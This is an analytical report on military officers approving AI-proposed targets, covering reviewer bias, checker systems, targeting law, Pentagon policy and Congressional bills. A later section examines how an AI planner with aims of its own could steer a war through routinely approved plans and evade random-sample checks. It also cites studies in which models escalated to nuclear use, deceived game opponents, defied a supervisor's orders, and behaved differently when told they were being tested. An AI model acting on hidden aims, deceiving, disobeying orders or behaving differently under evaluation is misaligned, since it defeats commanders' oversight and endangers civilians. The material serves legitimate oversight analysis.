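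A simpler change is to tell officers how often the software is wrong. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found in three medical experiments that such warnings made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Emphasising the risk of error worked better than emphasising accuracy, so "wrong in 10% of cases" should be a better label than "right in 90%". But officers who read the same label every day may stop noticing it.

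### Separate approvers, rival plans and fewer proposals

Talbert argues that the person who finds a target with AI should not also authorise the attack. American dynamic targeting already tends to work this way. Separating the roles takes more people and time, so Talbert suggests a short break or a second check for small units that cannot spare another officer. Talbert gives no test results for the proposal. Separation also achieves little if the approver simply trusts the finder.

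The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) has a stronger version, in which a second examiner checks firearms evidence without being told what the first one found. A headquarters could similarly give a second analyst the image without the label "command post" and ask what it shows. The commander would receive two opinions that are at least partly independent. But the second analyst may guess the answer, because images sent to a targeting cell rarely show ordinary houses.

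Showing rival plans is the most direct remedy for the triage trap, but each plan needs its own review, so a staff with 60 minutes and three plans has 20 minutes for each. A headquarters can test whether commanders weigh all three by hiding the rankings and shuffling the order. If commanders nearly always choose the plan listed first, regardless of its original rank, the alternatives are not affecting the decision.

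Capping the number of proposals guarantees that reviewers have time to check each one, but not that they will check carefully. B., the Israeli officer who described 20-second checks in Gaza, seems to have had time for longer ones. A cap also means giving up some sound targets, and staff may get around it by putting several buildings into one proposal.

Talbert observes that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. Making the two equally easy requires only small changes to the screen and no extra staff, but it will not help an officer who has no reason to question the target.

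### The five-second proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. Defences against incoming rockets and shells would be exempt.

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases the number mainly on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not form even a minimal understanding of the situation. Their understanding improved with more time up to about seven seconds, with smaller gains after that. For an upper bound, the article cites research in which soldiers had more trouble telling friend from foe when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds.

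The driving studies are reasonable evidence that two seconds is too short, but they do not show that five seconds is enough to judge whether a building is a barracks. That judgment depends on facts a person cannot see at a glance. The evidence for the upper bound is weaker still, because the age of position data does not measure how long a person needs to think.

ARI acknowledges that the delay would not guarantee meaningful oversight, and that officers also need training, good displays and a command culture in which they are expected to question the machine. ARI says the Patriot crew had under ten seconds before the battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, while the British inquiry put it at about a minute. In either case, a five-second minimum delay might not have changed the outcome.

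The rule would mostly affect weapons that might otherwise attack without waiting for a person. It would hardly change the approvals reported from Gaza, which took 20 seconds each, or those of an officer who approves 80 targets an hour with Maven, which take 45 seconds each. In most cases it would take little staff time, since five seconds on each of 1,000 proposals adds up to 83 minutes. But ARI concedes that even a few seconds could matter against an enemy whose weapons react instantly.

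A longer minimum review period for planned strikes would give officers more time to think, but they might just wait for the approval button to unlock. Comparing the share of errors officers catch before and after the change would show whether the delay helped.

### A second AI as checker

Software can check more proposals than any human staff can, and it doesn't get tired. A second AI could compare each target with recent images, look for conflicts between units, or search for reasons to reject a plan. Central Command added checks like these to Maven after the Minab strike.

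A checker adds more when it makes different mistakes from the planner. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are flawed, 30 because the planner reasoned badly and 20 because its database is out of date. A checker that uses the same database might catch 27 of the reasoning errors but only one of the data errors. Of the 22 flawed proposals that remain, 19 rest on outdated data that both systems used.

If the checker also wrongly flags 5% of the sound proposals, officers receive about 76 warnings, 28 of them correct. They can manage to investigate that many, but if they examine only those, nobody looks at the other 22 flawed proposals, which now appear to have passed two checks.

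Fresh data would help more than another copy of the same model. With new satellite images and business listings, the checker might catch 15 of the 20 data errors, leaving eight flawed proposals instead of 22. A model from another company may help with reasoning errors, but it will repeat the planner's mistake if it uses the same incorrect data.

A checker is also much easier to test than an officer. Testers can run thousands of plans with planted flaws through it on a separate computer, without using officers' time or risking an attack. They could then give the commander its catch rate for each kind of flaw, so officers know which kinds they still have to look for themselves.

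## What law and military policy require of the person who approves

How hard an officer has to look for a flaw is partly a legal question. The main written rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its duties fall on people who "plan or decide upon" an attack, which includes the staff who build a target list as well as the commander who signs it. Three of them bear directly on approval:

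- Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
- Do not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive.

Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the same duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Both governments also accept a duty to take feasible precautions.

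In case of doubt, the protocol requires treating a person as a civilian and a house or school as having no military use. This rule protects civilians only if the officer knows about the doubt. In the invented report on Building 14, the target had about a 43% chance of being valid, but the screen showed 0.91. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes someone in this position as applying the law to a picture of the situation that they cannot test.

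The duty to cancel has a similar limit, because it applies only when an error becomes apparent to someone who can act on it. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that this duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. At Minab, an analyst's correct note was in a tool that was not connected to the target database. The duty therefore adds little protection unless someone keeps checking targets after approval and can still reach the people who will fire.

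### Can haste make a check "not feasible"?

A 1996 protocol on mines and booby traps defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Lawyers commonly use the same definition for attacks in general. An officer with 45 seconds for each target cannot practicably study an hour of video, so what the law requires depends on whether the 45-second limit counts as one of the circumstances.

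The argument for taking it as given is that speed is itself a military consideration. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told ABC 17 News that AI is exponentially increasing the speed at which commanders and their staff must decide in battle. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that faster decisions can materially affect the outcome of a fight. If a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town, a longer check may lead to more civilian deaths than it prevents. Every attacker also chooses when to attack, and Article 57 sets no minimum review time and no maximum number of strikes a day.

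Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. Its example is ASGARD, a British targeting system presented at a 2025 exercise in Estonia as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. If self-imposed speed counted as an excuse, an army could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software. This reading of the law is persuasive, but it is an interpretation, because the treaty does not mention self-imposed haste.

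Much of the disagreement disappears when the officer's choices are separated from the commander's. Article 57 applies to both, and although a longer check may be impracticable for the officer at the screen, it is not for the commander who set the pace. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, likewise concludes that enough time must be spent verifying algorithm-generated targets.

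How much time there is for checking also depends on the target. A launcher may leave within minutes, but a building that has been on a list for decades will still be there tomorrow. A commander might still want to strike the building in the first hour, along with hundreds of other targets, to keep the advantage of surprise. A lawyer can weigh that advantage against the value of another check, but not if told only that the officer had no time.

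Software can also make checks easier. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that technology can raise the legal standard by making extra precautions feasible. They cite a Pentagon report that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% during an Army exercise. At that rate, a 100-minute check would take three minutes, and lack of time would be a much weaker reason to skip it.

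Nobody has independently verified the 97% figure, and Shoker and Dorsey point out that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. On this reading, a well-equipped army would also have a stricter duty than a poorly equipped enemy. Some commanders will think this unfair, but it follows from any test based on what is practicable, because a better-equipped army can do more.

By the same reasoning, a government creates its own constraint if it cuts the staff who could check a target and then says that checking was impracticable. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025.

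### How far Directive 3000.09 reaches

American policy has a separate rule on human judgement, written mainly for weapons. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find and point out possible targets.

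A weapon with built-in software that suggests targets therefore falls under the directive. It is much less clear whether the directive covers Maven, because Maven proposes targets for many weapons and is not itself a weapon. An officer could use Maven to approve hundreds of strikes by crewed aircraft without the directive clearly applying to the software.

Even for weapons, the directive's central phrase is vague. ARI notes that the directive does not define "judgment", so an operator who authorises a recommendation after only scanning it could comply. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July, Tan (2026) calls for an update and points out that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress was still proposing to build on the 2023 version that summer.

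Other policy in 2026 has mostly pushed for speed. In January, Hegseth issued an AI strategy, *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*. Shoker and Dorsey note that it emphasizes using frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, on the battlefield. One of its projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The strategy also requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which leaves suppliers less room to set their own limits. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that in June President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

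### Bills that would define the human role

Several proposals in Congress contain more detail about the person who approves. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills from May and June with the House and Senate versions of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill.

| Proposal | What it would require | What it leaves open |
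|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Commanders or operators who can supervise, intervene in or end the use of force, ensure legal compliance and understand the context | How much time and evidence they need |
| House defence bill, section 1524 | An update of Directive 3000.09 that also covers AI meant to recommend or materially influence decisions on force | The standard itself, which the Pentagon would write |
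| Senator Schiff's bill | A named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | Whether that commander could review the targets |
| Senator Gillibrand's bill | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs | Errors that the software makes confidently |
| Senator Kelly's bill | Training and design that help people understand the system, and records of targeting decisions | How to test whether people do understand it |

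Section 1647 comes closest to a definition. It calls the human role "ultimate human responsibility". The same phrase appears in the title of Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 4 June. But most of the definition concerns what a person is able to do. An officer who approves 80 targets an hour with Maven can supervise, intervene and stop a strike, and may understand the operation well, but could still miss nearly every flawed target. Just Security also asks whether people who validate hundreds of recommendations in a short time can exercise independent judgement.

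The Senate text would require training in how to question and override the software, according to Just Security. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Investigators could use these records to check what an officer had the chance to see. The Pentagon's operational testing office would test whether the systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

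By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defense authorization bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on one text, which they usually do in December or January. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging them to include strong safeguards (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). The House provision matters most for decision-support systems because it explicitly mentions software that only makes recommendations. If negotiators removed it, the biggest gap in the directive would remain open.

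Congress also heard testimony on 16 September at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot write legislation. The commission listed decision-support systems and the erosion of human control among its concerns in its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a software supplier, so the hearing could add little about how officers review targets.

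### The Red Cross, governments and the UN

Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until they have put safeguards in place, including limits that keep the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle. The demand clearly applies to a system like Lavender, which produced the names, but less clearly to software that warns staff that a supposed barracks is now a school. A ban broad enough to cover both would remove some of the checks that Central Command added after Minab.

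Since 2021, the ICRC has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons, including a ban on those that target people. It wants decision-support systems to aid human judgement without replacing it. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), a post on the ICRC's blog and not a statement of its position, adds that AI's unpredictability makes humanitarian law harder to apply.

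Governments mostly endorse human responsibility in general terms. Since 2022, British policy has required weapons that identify, select and attack targets to have human involvement appropriate to the context. States have also signed declarations on responsible military AI in The Hague, Seoul and Paris, but Human Rights Watch complains that the declarations' abstract language risks obscuring states' existing obligations.

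Many officers see a clear line between advice and control. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it. The distinction is sensible, but a signature on each strike doesn't show which of the two AI is doing.

The UN has divided its work in much the same way. In Geneva, a group of government experts discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The United States and Russia have resisted a legally binding agreement.

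Software that recommends targets would probably fall outside any rules that the Geneva talks produce. The talks have concerned weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and an officer who approves each target intervenes, at least formally. The experts could still define intervention to require real review. If they don't, a state could exempt a system from the rules by adding an approval button.

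A separate UN process on military AI in general covers decision-support systems. States held informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 under a General Assembly resolution of December 2025. Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing for these exchanges.

### A credit score as a sharper test

European data protection law has already dealt with an organisation that said it only gave advice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA refused to give details, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

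In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also said that counting only the bank's step as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, the credit agency that had calculated it, would have no duty to explain it.

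By this reasoning, Lavender's score would count as the decision if officers approved nearly every man who scored above the threshold. Whoever built the system and set the threshold would then have to explain the result, and could not answer only that an officer had approved it.

The ruling does not bind armed forces in targeting. It interprets the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, and member states' activities under the common foreign and security policy. The regulation does not govern American or Israeli targeting either. It also differs in subject from the law of war, which determines whom forces may attack, because it gives individuals rights against automated decisions on matters such as loans.

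The SCHUFA test, which asks whether a decision-maker "draws strongly" on a score, is easier to apply than "appropriate levels of human judgment" because investigators can compare scores with decisions. But like an approval rate, it does not measure the quality of the review, since a careful officer and a careless one may follow the score equally often. The test can show that the software deserves scrutiny as a decision-maker, but investigators can tell which officer was reviewing its output only by checking who caught known errors.

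### Who answers for an approved error

Just Security notes that existing rules on responsibility still apply when forces use AI. Under command responsibility, a commander can be guilty if subordinates commit crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But this requires a crime, and an honest mistake about a target is not usually a war crime, whether it began with a tired analyst or a mislabelled database.

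Some lawyers warn of an accountability gap when software causes a mistake. Others reply that the law has always had this gap, because it treats honest human mistakes the same way. That reply is right about a single error, but it is weaker when a commander knows from a sample that 10% of a list is wrong and still keeps the review at 20 seconds, because the commander has accepted those errors in advance. Courts have differed on whether this kind of recklessness is enough for a war crime.

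A state can be responsible under international law even when no individual is guilty, but someone still has to establish what happened. After reports of civilian deaths in AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Without a record of whether AI was used, investigators can question the person who signed but cannot tell whether the software misled that person.

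Developers are further from legal responsibility. The duty to review new weapons falls on states, and companies' responsibility to respect human rights under UN principles is not binding. American courts also protect military contractors from many claims over design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

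Yet developers can have a large influence on targeting. In a sworn declaration in June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Shoker and Dorsey criticise AI companies for drawing their "red lines" around fully autonomous weapons, while the companies' usual safety tests leave out the decision-support systems that forces already use. They want states to prove before deployment that a system works with its actual users at the actual pace of operations.

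Developers that set limits may also meet resistance. After the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's proposed safeguards and the company objected, the department designated it a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI. It is unreasonable to blame a supplier for every use that a government insists on controlling, but the supplier still chooses what to test and which weaknesses to disclose.

When responsibility is this spread out, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, whereas a human operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had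 to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because automation usually did the flying. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors. An officer who approves a wrong target after looking at a label and a small image for 45 seconds could easily be blamed in the same way.

Defenders of the signature reply that it keeps someone answerable, which gives investigators a person to question and gives that person a reason to refuse a doubtful target. This has some support from the experiment in which people made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy. If nobody signed, the staff, the supplier and the commander could each blame the others.

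Armed forces also hold people responsible for things they did not personally do. A ship's captain may be held responsible if the ship runs aground while the captain is asleep, because the captain trained the crew, set the watch and wrote the standing orders. This is a good reason to hold a commander responsible for errors in a targeting cell, but a poor one for blaming a junior officer who did not choose the software, the number of targets or the time allowed for each. Schiff's proposal to name a commander for each class of engagements would come closer to assigning responsibility correctly, especially if the same order recorded who had set the score threshold and the review time.

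## What routine approval would give an AI system with aims of its own

If officers approve nearly everything a planning system drafts, the system may have a large influence on where and how forces fight, even though no law gives it command. How much harm that could do depends on why its plans go wrong.

### Random mistakes, steady bias and separate aims

A planner that makes random mistakes might send a unit too far north one day and too far south the next. A planner with a steady bias repeats the same kind of mistake, although nobody chose it. It might favour air strikes, for instance, because of how its training scored plans. A planner with aims of its own adjusts its plans to bring about an outcome that it favours but its users do not. For example, it might favour wearing down the enemy's army when the government wants a short, limited war. It need not be conscious or hostile to do this.

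Suppose each of 400 approved plans moves a campaign one step towards a wider war or one step away from it. If the direction is random, the steps mostly cancel out, and the campaign typically ends about 20 steps (√400) from where it began. If 55% of the plans lead towards a wider war, the campaign ends an average of 40 steps closer to a wider war. The staff could easily overlook this bias, because chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 220 to 180 about one time in 20.

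A staff that knows an AI system has a steady bias toward air strikes can correct for it, perhaps by always asking for an alternative without them. This works less well when the system has an aim of its own, because different plans can serve the same aim in different situations.

Checking a random sample of plans also becomes less useful. Random mistakes turn up in trivial plans as often as in important ones, so a sample gives a reasonable estimate of how common they are. A system with an aim would have reason to depart from the commander's wishes only in plans that affect the aim. If 10 plans in 1,000 do, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including any of them. A commander worried about this should have someone independently check every high-stakes plan.

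Each approved plan also affects which later plans look good. Suppose a plan puts a fuel depot near a border because this saves a few lorry journeys. A month later, an attack across that border takes one day to prepare instead of four, and may now be the best option by the commander's own criteria. An officer who reviews the attack plan carefully will find nothing wrong with it. A random mistake could also put a depot in the wrong place, but the next mistake would be as likely to undo the effect as to add to it. If the AI system drafting the plans has a lasting aim, the effects accumulate. It then has more than the usual advantage of choosing the commander's options, because its earlier plans helped create the situation the commander now faces.

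### How approved drafts become influence over force

The argument from routine approval to influence over force has four steps:

1. The system drafts most of the plans.
2. Commanders approve nearly all of them with little change, and would approve nearly as many if the system favoured something else.
3. Forces carry out the approved plans.
4. What the system favours therefore affects what forces do, although no law or order has given it command.

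If the system drafts 90% of plans and commanders approve 95% of its drafts, about 86% of operations follow its drafts. That figure overstates the system's influence, because a human staff would often have planned the same thing. If the staff would have done so four times out of five, the system changes about 17% of operations. This gives it real authority that it does not formally hold, and that authority could be considerable if the 17% includes decisions about whether to widen a war.

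An AI system could steer a war in this way only if it kept the same aims from one plan to the next, influenced many decisions, and faced weak independent checks.

The most doubtful of these assumptions is that the system would have lasting aims. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into bias (consistent errors) and variance (errors that differ between attempts). Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures of future AI to look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

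This is good evidence against assuming that every failure has a purpose behind it. But most of the tasks were exam questions and programming problems, and newer models have surpassed the ones tested. Errors that are mostly variance can also include some bias. In the example of the 400 plans, most of the shifts cancel out, but the small consistent shift that remains still determines where the campaign ends up.

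The assumption that the system would influence many decisions has more support. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists a May 2024 contract to expand Maven across the combatant commands, the major headquarters that direct American forces. Thunderforge was also meant to spread to all of them eventually. As for independent checks, reviewers tend to miss rare errors even when looking for them, and staff cuts leave fewer people to look.

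### How models judge war in tests

Early evidence came from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which five language models made decisions for nations in simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, with rare cases of nuclear use. Those models are now obsolete, and later experiments better separate random behaviour from steady tendencies.

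*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest such study, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios. Each question was asked five times, with the answer options shuffled. In crisis scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, though use stayed below 2%. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked such a model only once could mistake a chance answer for one the model would give consistently.

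One steadier tendency was that models gave more nuclear answers when advising North Korea (31%, averaged across models) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate. They also had no human answers for comparison.

A difference in advice that depends on language is harder to defend, because no government is likely to have chosen it as a policy. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models advised one of two invented nations after nine fixed rounds of escalation, and only the language of the prompt varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

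How a prompt describes a crisis also affects how much models escalate. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) ran 3,604 simulated games about American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt raised the prospect of American coercion. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its usual level. The staff officer who writes the prompt may therefore influence the plan as much as the choice of model does.

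Deadlines can also change a model's behaviour. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 did so in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, so a test without deadlines would have made it look far more restrained. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing.

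Payne's models could also keep up a strategy over many turns. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announced intentions 84% of the time, which built trust. Once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions went further than it had announced. Claude was deceiving an opponent to reach a goal the game had given it. The result therefore shows that a model can pursue an aim consistently, but not that it has aims its users do not share.

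Drinkall tested targeting in 90 simulated air wars. In each war, the same model ran all six invented nations for 14 turns, and each nation could choose three of 30 actions per turn.

| Model | Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | Simulations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth |

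Five of the 30 available actions were attacks on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Choosing at random would have produced about 42 such attacks in a simulation with the maximum of 252 actions, but even the worst model chose them only about 1.4% of the time. The models mostly avoided these targets, but a lawful planner should never propose them. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to use force. The models tested are also now old.

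The harm also grew as the wars went on. Strikes on civilian targets and on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations were expected to kill an average of 16.5 civilians each in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five. Earlier decisions can evidently lead to worse ones without any hidden aim, and a reviewer who looks at one turn at a time could miss the trend.

A planner that does well in tests may behave differently in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The 32 scenarios combined high or low values for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model judged every scenario 20 times, ten of them with an added sentence stating that the model was being tested for alignment with human values.

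That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop in all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models without the sentence, but adding it made civilian deaths the largest influence on 12, mainly because success and public support had less effect. There was little evidence that the effect of civilian deaths increased across the models as a group.

Chupilkin stresses that this does not show deception. The sentence may have worked as a hint about which answer the researcher wanted. Either way, an armed force that announces the purpose of its safety test may learn little about how the planner weighs success against civilian deaths in ordinary use.

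The experiments provide good evidence of random error and of steady tendencies that nobody chose, but much less evidence of separate aims. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, but disobeying an order in a simulation does not establish an aim that lasts across many decisions. The causes of escalation are also unsettled, as League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* after running a wargame with AI players.

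### Losing influence without a hostile system

People could lose influence over armed forces even if no AI system had aims of its own. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they cannot function without them. A government needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, so it cannot ignore their interests entirely. If machines do more of this work, the government depends less on people's consent. Elections and oversight boards may continue, but officials increasingly rely on AI to tell them what to decide.

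Fujimoto and Benz apply this to military competition. Each country fears that a rival with faster systems will win, so each removes people from more decisions, even if both would be safer keeping people involved. They suggest that countries might therefore also want their adversaries to keep humans in control. A commander's signature could survive this process for a long time, since keeping it puts a country at almost no disadvantage.

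*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A serious failure or a shortage of money could interrupt it. This objection applies less to the argument about military approval, because officers can approve machine-generated proposals in bulk with existing software.

### What stands in the way

Many people carry out a military plan, and any of them may refuse. In September 1983, sunlight reflected off clouds caused Soviet satellites to register five incoming American nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was supposed to report the attack to his superiors but declared it a false alarm.

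Petrov had reason to doubt what he saw, but drivers taking fuel to a new border depot have no reason to doubt their orders, so refusal protects better against a shocking order than against a series of reasonable ones. When staffs shrink, fewer people see enough of the whole plan to object. If one system serves many headquarters, a refusal at one may leave the same plan in force elsewhere.

Separate computer networks are another obstacle, because software in one headquarters cannot see or change what happens in another. This limits how far a single fault can spread and makes it harder for copies to coordinate. But copies of the same model can favour the same outcome without communicating. If 20 headquarters each use a planner with the same slight preference for escalation, all 20 will tend towards escalation. The Pentagon's command-and-control strategy also aims to share information across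 the services, and includes work to integrate nuclear command systems. Smaller staffs may add to the pressure to connect networks, since they have fewer people to move information between them by hand.

Commanders can also compare plans from rival systems and human staffs. Jensen and colleagues found statistically significant differences between 27 of the 28 pairs of models in crisis scenarios, so a second model's plan would often reveal a useful disagreement. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, so a commander would learn little from agreement between models on that question.

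Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Suppose two AI planners each get 10% of plans wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same plan 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.75, both would be wrong nearly 8% of the time.

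Forecasting may exaggerate the problem, since a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Some models may also have seen answers to the questions in their training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excessive agreement depend heavily on which models and questions researchers choose, and on how much agreement they expect from independent models. Even so, headquarters that all use one system would be checking it against itself, and a staff too small to draft its own plan could not supply a human alternative for comparison.

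The remaining objection is that none of these simulations and benchmarks documents an AI planner in military service that pursued hidden aims, and none set out to look for one. Commanders therefore have better grounds for worrying about random error and unintended bias. They should not rule out hidden aims just because a planner passed an announced test, nor should they treat every good result as a sign of concealment, since nothing could then count against the suspicion.

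Investigators would need records of many plans, and independent plans to compare them with, to tell whether a run of bad outcomes came from the planner's own aims or from chance. If there were no independent plans because staffs were small and shared one system, a lack of evidence would be a much weaker reason to think the planner had no aims of its own.
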